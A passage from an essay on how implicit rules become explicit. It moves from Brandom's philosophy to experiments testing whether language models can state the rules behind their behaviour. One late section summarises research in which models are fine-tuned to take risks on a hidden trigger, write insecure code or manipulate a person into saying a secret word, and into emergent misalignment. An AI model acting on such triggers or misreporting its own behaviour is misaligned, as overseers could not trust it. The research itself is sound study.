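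Brandom builds the meaning of a sentence from three relations between such standings. Someone committed to the claim that the curtains are red is also committed to the claim that they are not blue. Entitlement passes from one claim to another too, but less strictly. Someone entitled to say that a match is dry has some entitlement to say that it will light when struck, but loses that second entitlement on learning that the match is extremely cold. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People do hold incompatible commitments, so they need others to point them out.

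Each participant keeps their own score, and there is no official one. The scores may differ, and much of conversation consists of finding out where.

### The big bad wolf

Suppose an English teacher has for years changed "a little lovely house" to "a lovely little house" in her students' essays without being able to explain why. When a student asks, she works out a rule that opinion words come before size words. The student then asks about "the big bad wolf", where the size word comes first.

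When the teacher stated her rule, she became committed to everything that follows from it, including that "bad big wolf" is right and "big bad wolf" is wrong, although she was not thinking about wolves. The student adds this commitment to his score for her. He has also recorded that she accepts "big bad wolf", since she read the story to the class last week without correcting it. These commitments are incompatible, so on his score she has lost her entitlement to the rule, at least until she answers him.

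She could insist that the story is wrong, but she would have to correct everyone who tells it. She could repair the rule instead. English speakers like to put a short "i" before an "a" or an "o", as in "tick-tock", and she might say that this habit overrides the usual order. This new claim can be tested too, and the student tries it on "a big ugly building", which sounds fine to both of them and has no such pair of vowels. She might then say only that opinion *usually* comes before size. This fits both examples, but she can no longer mark a phrase wrong just because it has the opposite order. Or she could withdraw the rule and go back to correcting essays by ear.

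While she only corrected by ear, the student could accept or ignore her corrections, but he could not ask whether they were consistent, because she had not claimed anything that an example could contradict. Once she put her practice into words, her statement could count for or against other claims, including her own, and they could count for or against it. This is what Brandom means by making a rule explicit. She turned something she did into a claim that she could defend and others could challenge, rather than reading out a sentence that had been inside her all along.

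Brandom thinks that logical words let people state the rules they already follow. Someone who infers "it's coloured" from "it's red" already treats that inference as a good one. With the words "if" and "then", she can say that if something is red then it is coloured, and somebody else can disagree. Words such as "ought" and "correct" let people state rules of conduct in the same way. Salis describes this as a community adding to what it can express, so that shared know-how becomes know-that, which its members can examine and improve.

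The student made his challenge by asking a question, but Brandom's simplest model of a language contains only assertions and inferences. Millson (2014), in *How to Ask a Question in the Space of Reasons*, argues that such a practice would not be a language, and that its speakers must also be able to ask questions. If Millson is right, stating a rule requires some way to ask the speaker for a reason, as well as the ability to produce sentences and draw conclusions from them.

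### Does the account escape its own dilemma?

The teacher and her student already speak English, but Brandom also wants to explain how any practice comes to have rules. Hattiangadi thinks he fails to do this. On her reading, he holds that a person is committed because others attribute a commitment to them. Attributing a commitment is a practical attitude, a way of treating someone, and in the simplest case it is a disposition to punish. Brandom imagines early hominids who have no language or concepts but beat one another with sticks for doing the wrong thing.

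Hattiangadi imagines two members of such a community. John points at something and says "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. When she later punishes him, it could be for breaking a commitment to say that the thing is not blue, or a commitment to say that it is not "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before some date and blue otherwise. Emma cannot have either commitment in mind, because she has no concepts yet. If her dispositions determine which one he broke, then Brandom is relying on the kind of theory he rejected. If instead she punishes John because she has grasped a rule about what follows from "red", she needs another rule to judge whether she has grasped it correctly.

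Hattiangadi considers several ways to rescue Brandom's account. One is that Emma can simply perceive what John is committed to. But then commitments would exist before anybody attributed them, and Brandom holds that norms are in some sense "creatures of ours". Another is that we, as interpreters, supply the norms when we describe the hominids, much as an anthropologist applies familiar standards to an unfamiliar people. Explicit talk about norms would then be a condition for implicit norms, the reverse of the order Brandom wants. A third is that Brandom takes norms for granted and does not try to explain them. Hattiangadi grants that this fits most of Brandom's book, but not his announcement that he will meet Wittgenstein's challenge.

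Salis replies that she has misunderstood sanctions. Following Joseph Heath, Salis distinguishes external sanctions, which condition behaviour as a blow from a stick does, from internal ones, which change what a person is entitled to do. Brandom's example of an internal sanction is a community barring an offender from its weekly festival. Even a blow can be an internal sanction if both parties understand it as a response to a broken expectation. It is then a move in a game, which a description of the physical event alone cannot capture. Salis holds that nobody can ask from outside the practice what John was punished for. Participants already know, and an outsider who asks has set aside their point of view, on which the whole account depends.

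This is a fair defence of how an established practice works. It does little to explain Emma's case, because Hattiangadi asked how Emma could know the answer without any concepts. Salis accepts that the account will frustrate people who want norms explained in terms of something else, but thinks they should give up that demand because attempts to do so fail anyway. Heath himself noticed that everyday sanctions often look external, as when parents refuse to pass a dish until a child asks nicely.

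The dispute matters less for stating rules than for the origin of norms. One can agree with Hattiangadi that Brandom has not explained how creatures without language could bind one another, and still accept Brandom's description of what the teacher took on when she answered her student. Hattiangadi concludes that philosophers should give dispositional theories another chance. If one succeeded, it might support the rest of Brandom's theory, but the claim that stating a rule requires a community would then need a new argument, since a person living alone has dispositions too.

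### What is a commitment?

*Making "Reasons" Explicit* (Laurier, 2009) raises a problem for Brandom's claim that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. People are permitted to do whatever they are obliged to do, but they are often committed to things they are not entitled to. If you say you will kill your neighbour, you are in a sense committed to doing it, but this gives you no good reason to do it. And if being committed to something meant not being entitled to do otherwise, a person with two conflicting commitments could not be entitled to carry out either of them, although Brandom allows that they can be.

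Laurier then asks whether commitments are a matter of right and wrong at all. On Brandom's account, nobody can be committed to the sky's being red without also being committed to its not being blue, so this is not a requirement that anyone could fail to meet. But someone can *acknowledge* that the sky is red and refuse to acknowledge that it is not blue, and that would be irrational. Laurier therefore proposes to explain inference through what people acknowledge, and finds it hard to see why commitments are still needed.

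The teacher's case suggests an answer. She had not acknowledged anything about wolves before the student spoke, but he was right that her rule already covered them. It would be difficult to describe what he found without the idea that a commitment can reach further than the speaker has noticed. Laurier is still right about where she could go wrong. Once she had stated her rule, she could not avoid being committed to "bad big wolf", and her honesty showed only in what she did when he pointed it out. So finding out whether somebody treats a stated rule as binding requires looking at how they respond to its consequences, including the unwelcome ones.

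### Could one person do it alone?

Laurier's proposal also makes a community look less necessary, since a person can acknowledge things in private. Imagine a woman shipwrecked on an island who writes in a notebook that she will eat shellfish only in the cold months. One day in May she eats some, and that evening she finds the rule in her notebook and concludes that she has broken it. She appears to have stated a rule, violated it and corrected herself with nobody else present.

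Wittgenstein's worry is that she could just as easily decide that May had always counted as a cold month, and no one would be in a position to object. Whatever seemed right to her would be right. Shellfish might make her ill in May, but that would show that eating it was unwise without showing what her rule required.

In *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), Simon Blackburn answered that a community is no better off than an individual. If all its members decided that May was a cold month, nobody would be left to object. Anything that helps a community distinguish being right from seeming right should be available to an individual too. This is a serious problem for theories on which the majority decides what is right. Brandom can reply that his theory gives nobody final authority. Each person keeps their own score, and a single dissenter may be right when everyone else is wrong. The woman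 on the island can do something similar, since in June she can criticise what she did in May. But her earlier self cannot reply, and she can excuse herself whenever she likes.

Donald Davidson took a position between these two. He thought that speakers must be able to interpret each other but need not share a language, so two people who used words quite differently could still understand each other. On this view, stating a rule would require a second person but not a shared set of rules. Gauker thinks that Davidson was wrong to deny that languages are essentially shared, and that because of this mistake he never addressed how basic communication works.

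The individualist seems right about single occasions. Ryle's smoker did not have to tell anybody about his resolution for it to bind him. But he learned what a resolution is from other people, and so did the woman on the island, who was shipwrecked with a language and a habit of keeping her word. A clean test would require a person who had been alone since birth and still wrote down rules, and there is no such person to examine. The argument does support the claim that people learn from others how to bind themselves. It also gives some reason to think that other people make a stated rule harder to escape, but much less reason to think that accuracy requires a community. The woman could correctly record what she eats, month by month, even if nobody ever read it.

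### Rules with a standard wording

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also tie explicit rules to a community, but for different reasons. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, wants to explain how people, and perhaps AI systems, know what behaviour suits a situation. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm if a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. A pattern is conventional if people continue it because of precedent.

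Disapproval can work without reaching the offender, because people also learn norms from gossip. It also depends on why someone failed, not just on the result. Leibo and colleagues cite a study by Mathew and Boyd of the Turkana, herders in Kenya who sometimes raid other groups for cattle. Mathew and Boyd told participants stories about a warrior who had failed to help in a fight. Participants were more willing to criticise him, refuse to lend him an animal or keep him from marrying their daughter if he was a coward than if he was unskilled. Unlike Emma, the participants could tell what a punishment was for, but they also had a language in which to think about it.

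In this theory, norms are explicit if the community can state them in precise, standard words that its members use to judge whether someone has broken them. Laws are the clearest case. Proverbs also count, although Leibo and colleagues think they make poor guides, because a saying short enough to remember leaves out most of what a complicated situation calls for. Implicit norms have no agreed wording. People in the same community know when someone is standing too close in conversation, but if asked for the right distance, they give different figures or show it with their hands. Many people also know when a tip is too small without being able to say how large it should have been.

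People may also defend an implicit norm with reasons that do not explain their judgment. In research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, participants condemned a family for eating its dead pet dog and looked for a reason, such as the risk of illness. When they were reminded that the dog was thoroughly cooked, they dropped that reason and tried another. They eventually ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Leibo and colleagues take this to mean that an implicit norm had guided the judgment from the start.

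They model a person as something like a language model, which continues a pattern from what came before. An explicit norm is text that the person recalls and that steers what comes next. An implicit norm is already in the network's weights. With enough repetition, an explicit norm becomes implicit, much as Smolensky expected a rule in words to become a skill. Explicitation would have to reverse this process by putting what is in the weights into words.

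The theory describes only what a community treats as a mistake, and Brandom wanted to explain more than that. A sceptic could still ask which of many possible patterns a precedent establishes. Leibo and colleagues have less need to answer, because they want their theory to be judged by its usefulness, not as an account of what people really are.

The two accounts also disagree about when a rule becomes explicit. Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour on which everyone expects drivers to do 75. If a driver tells her passenger, "You should do 75 here," then for Brandom she has made the custom explicit, because the passenger can now point to the sign and ask her to defend what she said. For Leibo and colleagues, the norm stays implicit until drivers in general share a standard way of stating it and judge one another by it. Similarly, the teacher's student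 could challenge her rule about adjectives as soon as she stated it, but for Leibo and colleagues it would become an explicit norm only if other teachers adopted her wording and began to mark essays by it.

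## Can a language model state the rule it applies to examples in front of it?

Arthur Reber's participants could sort strings of letters by a rule that they could not report. Researchers can give a language model a similar test. They put labelled examples in its prompt, ask it to label some new ones, and ask it for the rule. The model's weights don't change while this happens, so whatever it learns about the rule comes from the text in front of it. (A rule that training has put into the weights is a different matter, because the model then has no examples to look back at.)

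A model can state a rule more easily when the examples are in the prompt, but its statement is then harder to interpret. The model can work out a rule by rereading the examples, as anyone who saw the prompt could. Even if that rule is correct, it might not describe how the model labelled the new cases. So the experimenter has to check the stated rule against the model's own labels as well as the true rule.

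### Strings of five words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which used a dataset called ArticulateRules. Each example is a string of five words or digits, labelled "True" or "False" according to a rule, such as whether the string starts with "lizard", contains a digit, or repeats the word "frog". There are 29 types of rule. The model sees dozens of labelled strings and labels one more. In a separate prompt, it sees labelled strings and has to state the rule.

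A model's labels on ordinary strings are consistent with many rules. A model that labels "song rome rain snow paris" as True could be responding to the word "paris", to those five letters wherever they occur, or to any French city. Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered the test strings in 15 ways. They changed "paris" to "parisian", "cat" to "gato" and "bush" to "shrub", misspelled "receive", and put a space inside "frog". A model that follows the rule "contains the word 'paris'" should label the string with "parisian" False. No set of tests can exclude every alternative. For example, a model that responds to either "lizard" or the made-up word "zyrpluk" would give the same labels as one that responds only to "lizard", because "zyrpluk" appears in none of the strings. The researchers settled for a rule that predicts the model's labels over a wide range of cases.

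Each model was scored on the three types of rule whose examples it labelled most accurately. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are OpenAI models, and Curie is a smaller relative of GPT-3.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right rule from two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

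GPT-3 labelled the strings almost as well as GPT-4, but it could hardly ever state the rule, and it did no better than chance when it only had to choose between two statements. This is the gap Ryle described between knowing how and knowing that. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to answer questions, whereas this version of GPT-3 only continued text.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3. They trained it to label strings until it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for ten types of rule. When they asked this model for its rule, it was wrong all 200 times. Next they trained it on correct explanations for nine of the types and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested all ten. The model still scored 0% on seven of the ten types and above 15% on only one.

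Nine types of rule offer little variety to learn from. It is also uncertain how well the plain English rules described this model. When the researchers left out of the training one kind of alteration, added formatting marks, GPT-3 scored above 90% on strings with those marks for only three of the ten types, so it may have partly learned the particular alterations it had seen. That could explain some imprecise answers but is unlikely to explain 200 wrong ones, especially as the grading accepted any rule that matched the model's behaviour. Most of the work dates from before June 2023, and GPT-4's 72% already suggested that the failure might not last.

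### What makes an object "wudsy"?

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 harder rules and checked the rules it stated against its own labels. They borrowed the task from a 2016 experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues, in which people learned the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Each object has one of three sizes, three colours and three shapes. The learner sees a set of up to five objects, decides which are wudsy, and then gets the correct answers before the next set. There are 25 sets, about 75 objects in total. GPT-4 received the objects as text, for example "medium blue rectangle".

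Of the 112 rules, 34 are propositional, meaning that whether an object is wudsy depends only on its own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 depend on what else is in the set, as in "the only blue object", so they need quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

Before each new set, GPT-4 had to state its current rule and then label the objects. Loo and colleagues turned each stated rule into a short computer program to see how it would label the same objects. On the propositional rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule for 96.3% of objects. But its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34 rules (44.1%). A Bayesian model, which builds candidate rules out of logical words and weighs them by how well they fit the evidence, got 82.4% right.

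On the rules with quantifiers, GPT-4's labels matched the rules it stated for 95.5% of objects in the sample the researchers checked, but none of its 78 final rules was correct. The Bayesian model's final rules were correct 22.7% of the time.

| True rule | GPT-4's final rule | Labels that GPT-4's rule accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Not a circle | Triangle or rectangle | 100% |
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% |
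| Blue and a circle | Large and blue | 85% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or small rectangle | 70% |
| Both blue and a circle, or neither | Green or a triangle | 53% |
| The only blue circle in the set | Small blue circle | 98% |
| Same colour as all others of its shape | Blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle | 58% |
| One of the smallest in the set | Large, or a medium triangle, or a small rectangle or triangle | 35% |

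GPT-4's versions of "not a circle" and "circle or blue" are long-winded but correct, since every object is a circle, a triangle or a rectangle. Its version of "blue and a circle" was "large and blue", which is much worse than the 85% agreement makes it look. Of the 27 kinds of object, three are blue circles and three are large and blue, with only one kind in both groups. The two rules therefore disagree about four kinds and agree about the other 23, or 85%. A rule that nothing is wudsy would be wrong about only three. The Bayesian model in effect chose that rule. Its answer, "larger than itself", is true of no object and accounted for 91% of the labels.

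When rules involved quantifiers, GPT-4 seems to have listed the features of objects labelled wudsy, and its final rules never compared an object to its neighbours. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes do the same, because they assume that nobody would design a sorting task in which one object's label depends on the others. A similar split appeared later with pictures, when *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) asked newer models for the rules behind simple arrangements of shapes. GPT-5 correctly answered that one group of pictures all contained something red. For a group defined by pairs of shapes, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly answered that each shape occurs an even number of times and that there are at least two colours.

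A wrong rule can still be a faithful self-report if the model was following it. Loo and colleagues interpret the high agreement this way, and think the simplest explanation is that GPT-4's statements and labels come from the same representation inside the model.

### Did the statement describe the labels or produce them?

Another explanation is at least as simple. GPT-4 stated its rule, such as "large and blue", before it labelled any objects, so the rule was already in the text it was continuing when it labelled the first one. Language models are good at applying written rules, so GPT-4 may have followed what it had just written. Its labels would then match the rule almost perfectly, even if it had not been using that rule before stating it. In that case, the stated rule would be more like Ryle's resolution to smoke less than like a description of an existing habit.

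Asking GPT-4 to state a rule made its labels less accurate. In an earlier experiment, Loo and colleagues had asked only for labels, and GPT-4 got 98.7% right on propositional rules over the last quarter of the objects. When it also had to state a rule, its accuracy fell to 93.4%, so it made about five times as many errors. On rules with quantifiers, its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.7%.

GPT-4 also seems not to have used its stated rules when nobody asked for them. Without being asked for a rule, it had an average error rate of 1.3% over 34 rules. Following "Green or a triangle", which gets 47% of the labels wrong, would alone have added 47 ÷ 34 ≈ 1.4 percentage points to that average. Following "Small triangle or small rectangle", which gets 30% wrong, would have added another 30 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.9. Those two rules would therefore have caused more errors than GPT-4 made on all 34. The comparison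 is rough, because the 47% and the 30% cover every object in the list and the 1.3% covers only the last quarter. Still, GPT-4 evidently labelled some objects more accurately than its stated rules would have.

High agreement is also a poor guide here because even a model built to label by rules can fall short of it. The Bayesian model's labels matched its leading rule only 90.2% of the time, since its designers had added some random errors to make it behave more like people.

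Asking for the label first prevents the stated rule from influencing it, but the label can then influence the stated rule. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), an unfinished project at Brown University, used this order in a follow-up to the wudsy experiment with a small Llama model from Meta. After the model labelled an object, the researchers sometimes swapped its answer, for instance from True to False, before it stated its rule. The stated rule changed after about 90% of these swaps.

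It is partly sensible for the stated rule to change when a label does, since the rule has to fit every label on the page. But the model's original computation had led to the original label, so a report of that computation would have stayed the same, or at least conflicted with the new label. The stated rule looks more like a justification of whatever answer was in front of the model. The researchers also looked for an internal state that, when altered, would change both the label and the stated rule, but found none for the two rules they tried. The model was so small that it could barely do both tasks at once, so a larger one might behave differently.

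### Asking separately

A third arrangement avoids both problems. The experimenter asks the model for labels in one prompt and for its rule in another, then applies the rule to the same cases and compares the results with the model's labels. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did this in *Beyond Prediction* with four models from 2024 and early 2025, made by Alibaba, Meta, Google and Mistral.

Each case in their experiment had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and only a few attributes affected the label. A rule might require all of several conditions, any one of them, or at least a certain number, such as two out of three. The prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled cases, enough to leave only one possible rule of the given kind, so if a model stated a different rule, the cause was not a lack of evidence.

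When the models only labelled new cases, they were right 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of rule. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, the labels were right only 50% to 63% of the time; guessing would give 50%. A model's stated rule gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the cases that the model had labelled correctly.

The models did not apply the true rules perfectly either, so a model that stated a wrong rule may still have been accurately reporting the one it used. But the models' labels were right three quarters of the time, while the rules they stated would have done little better than chance, so those rules cannot be what produced the labels.

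No model ever picked out exactly the attributes that mattered. On average, the models listed about seven, which was nearly all the attributes. GPT-4's long lists of colours and shapes may be a milder form of the same error. When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered, at which levels, and, where relevant, how many conditions a case had to meet, they wrote 81% to 100% of the rules correctly in the required form. Asking them to reason step by step or revise their answers did not reliably help.

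### Right answers from odd rules

Newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, do better at stating rules, but the rules they state can be strange. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 puzzles made of coloured grids in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for the rule and the finished grid together, and judged each rule by hand.

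o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles when the grids were written out as numbers, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the idea behind the puzzle. For people this was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify about another fifth of the human rules.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fit the examples only because of the arbitrary numbers the researchers had given the colours. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack. Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This worked because the shapes on top happened to hide much of the bottom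 one.

Beger and colleagues treat such rules as evidence that a high score can hide a lack of humanlike understanding, and they are probably right. But as self-reports, the odd rules are fairly encouraging. If Claude had been making up a plausible explanation from what people usually write, it would naturally have chosen "take the bottom shape" over a rule about boxes. The finished grid also matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases for all three models. The rule came before the grid, which raises the same doubt as in GPT-4's case. But a reasoning model has usually worked on the puzzle at length before it writes either, so its rule may summarise that earlier work.

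A stated rule may also apply only to one attempt. Each model tried the same 48 puzzles three times, and its stated rule fell into the same category (as intended, unintended but workable, or wrong) all three times for only a little over half of them. The question "how do you solve this?" may therefore have no single true answer.

To find out whether Claude used the boxes, a researcher would need more grids, including some where the bottom shape fills its box better than the others do. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) has puzzles with ten test grids each, which would allow this, though it did not collect stated rules. The best model it tested got 63% of single grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either had the rule or didn't, the two figures would be close together. If it had an independent 63% chance on each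 grid, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So the models apparently found a dependable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, something that worked on only some grids, and one correct grid is weak evidence for either.

### Stating a rule and acting on it

Labelling an object takes one step, but most skills take several. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built HERO'S JOURNEY, a set of text games in which a player must work out a hidden rule from accounts of earlier adventures and then act on it. In one game, a warrior must defeat the guardian of a castle. The guardian's class determines the required size of the weapon, and its role determines the colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a warrior facing a guardian who is both must buy a colossal grey weapon before travelling to the castle. A player who picks the wrong weapon has to start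 again. In other games, the rule determines which extra step to take, such as drinking a potion, and when to take it.

Players can also win by trying every weapon, so the score rewards speed. If there are n possibilities and the player succeeds on try t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With nine weapons, a player who succeeds on the first try has an efficiency of 1. Success on the second try gives (9/2 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.44, and success on the ninth gives 0. The researchers multiply this efficiency by the share of games won. Separately, they show the player the same accounts and ask it to state the rule. Another language model marks the answer from 0 to 2.

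Across 48 combinations of model and game, the scores for playing and for stating the rule had a rank correlation of 0.54. (A value of 1 means that the two scores rank the combinations identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.) For the seven people who took part, the correlation was 0.85. People who could not state the rule mostly played badly, but some models, especially Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well while scoring close to zero for their stated rules.

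One reason is that a model can win by copying. If the earlier adventurers used only a few weapons, picking one of those will often work. Zheng and colleagues varied how many informative accounts GPT-5.4-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B could read. In several games, the models improved until there were just enough accounts to fix the rule, then levelled off even with twice as many, as one would expect from a player who uses the rule. In at least one other game, the models' scores rose and fell with the chance of winning by copying.

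The correlation is weaker evidence about self-reports than it may appear. Good models will tend to do well at both tasks, and hard games will lower both scores, even if the statement and the play are otherwise unrelated. The marking also compares the stated rule with the true one, not with what the player did. A model that copied weapons and said so would get no marks, though its report would be faithful. Even a model that knows the right weapon may fail to go and buy it, as GPT-5.4-mini sometimes did.

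### Training a model to state the rule

GPT-3 failed to learn to state its rules even from correct explanations. Liu and colleagues tried again with Qwen2.5-7B, a newer and much smaller model, to which they added an adapter. They trained it on rules like "at least two out of three" and tested it on rules it had not seen.

Before training, the model stated none of the rules correctly. After training only on stating rules, it got 96% of them right, but its accuracy in labelling new cases fell from 64% to 50%, the level of guessing. It was like Ryle's weak chess player, who can recite every maxim but still plays badly. After training on both tasks together, it stated 97% of the rules and labelled 98% of the cases correctly. It did about as well on rules that required all of several conditions, or any one of them, although its training had included neither kind.

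So a network can learn to put a rule into words from examples, and GPT-3's failure does not reflect a limit on networks in general. It is less clear whether Qwen learned to describe its own behaviour. The training rewarded it for stating the true rule in one task and for giving the true label in the other, so its statements and labels could agree just because both were correct. The version that could state rules but not apply them was nearly as accurate in stating them. A better test would be to train the model to label cases by a slightly wrong rule, show it examples of the right one, and see which rule it states.

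## Can a model state what training put into its weights?

Researchers can fine-tune a model on examples of a rule and then ask for the rule in a prompt that contains none of them, so the model cannot reread them. If the training data never describe the rule, the model also cannot simply repeat a description. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes nontrivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in its context.

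### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between cities. Five of the cities had code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and the data related them only to places at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance puts the unknown city somewhere on a large circle, so the model had to combine several examples to locate it. After about 5,000 examples per city, the researchers asked ten fine-tuned models which city each code name stood for. The models gave the right name 56% of the time.

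In another task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, with each function given a random six-letter name. It could then write out most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. This is closer to explicitation than naming a city is, because the function is the rule behind the model's own answers. GPT-3 had failed to state such a rule after Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned it to label strings.

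A model might answer "x + 14" just because it looks like a typical function. As a control, Treutlein and colleagues therefore checked how often the model gave the same definition when asked about the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did better than the control. The researchers also put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 then did worse, so the fine-tuned models were probably not recalling training examples and working out the rule on the spot. But the comparison favoured fine-tuning, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing about the examples in its prompt.

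Some models' output probabilities reflected their training data more accurately than their written answers did. After training on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, models often misidentified the coin. But models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, and the researchers could use these probabilities to classify 22 of 24 models correctly. Telling the two coins apart takes at least 122 flips, so the models had combined evidence from many flips, though not strongly enough to determine their written answers.

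The code names may have helped by giving each model a label under which to store what it learned. In a version without names, each training example came from one of two functions, chosen at random. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the control, at picking the right pair of functions from a list. Self-report may be difficult for the same reason, since a model's own habits don't usually come with names.

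### "Bold"

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to consistently choose either the safe or the risky option, without labelling the options as safe or risky, and then asked the models about themselves. Cocola (2025), who repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, gives an example in which Galaxy A has 100 stars to discover and Galaxy B has either 200 or none. The model answers only "A" or "B". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) quotes a typical result from the original experiment. When asked how it would describe its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, a model answered "Risk-seeking".

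The natural control is a second model trained on the same questions with the opposite answers. Cocola trained both kinds and asked each for one word describing its attitude. The risk-seeking model most often answered "bold", and the two models also rated their appetite for risk differently. On a second set of questions, with random payoffs and probabilities, both models also learned their preferences, but both most often answered "optimistic". A model can therefore learn much the same habit from different examples but describe it well in one case and badly in the other.

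Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game in which they try to get a person to say a secret word. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models with the smallest possible adapter, which had a rank of 1 and changed one table of weights in one layer. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that would mean training 8,192 numbers. The models described their habit correctly in all answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 56% to 66% of those about the word game.

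In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest why so little training is enough. They studied Google's Gemma 3 12B and compared a layer's output with and without its adapter. The adapter pushed the model's activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, along nearly the same line whatever the text was, even for a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When the researchers replaced the adapter with a fixed push of this kind, called a steering vector, the model still described itself as risky or safe. For the safe model, the words the vector favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and several foreign words for reduction, but also the unrelated word "clarinet".

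Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of caution, which many other parts of the network use, and that fine-tuning strengthened it. This one change would then affect both the choices and the self-description, which would make the self-description less impressive. Training a model towards risk also changes other preferences. Cocola's risk-seeking model became more likely to prefer "alternative conspiracy media" to documentaries, although its training data mentioned neither. A model's description of itself as "bold" may be another effect of a broader change in character.

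Training also doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to describe oneself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the steering vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and that neither had much effect on self-descriptions in the other area. Conditional rules may also be harder to report. Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that the models could report having such a trigger. But when Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma, the model followed the conditional rule almost perfectly but reported it less accurately than it had before training.

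In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) later tracked how models described themselves as training changed their behaviour and then changed it back. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after further training on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

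A trivia model might call itself evil simply because it has learned to answer questions wrongly. This objection applies less to the code models. Their self-ratings rose only to 0.36, which fits their lower harmfulness. After retraining, the trivia models' self-ratings fell to 0.14, while their harmfulness was still 0.43. The scales differ, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question, but anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the retraining removed more of the harmfulness than it did.

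### A hundred characters with random tastes

A general change in character might produce the word "bold", but it could not produce 500 separate numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random tastes in one kind of thing. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The score of an option was

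U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted for the range of possible values. The character chose the option with the higher score. This is the loan network's sum with five inputs instead of two.

Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area, −40 for ceiling height, 10 for natural light, 60 for quiet and −70 for walkability. (The numbers are made up for illustration.) He wants a large, quiet condo with low ceilings, in an area where it is hard to walk anywhere. With every attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1, two condos might compare like this:

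| | Floor area | Ceiling height | Light | Quiet | Walkability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
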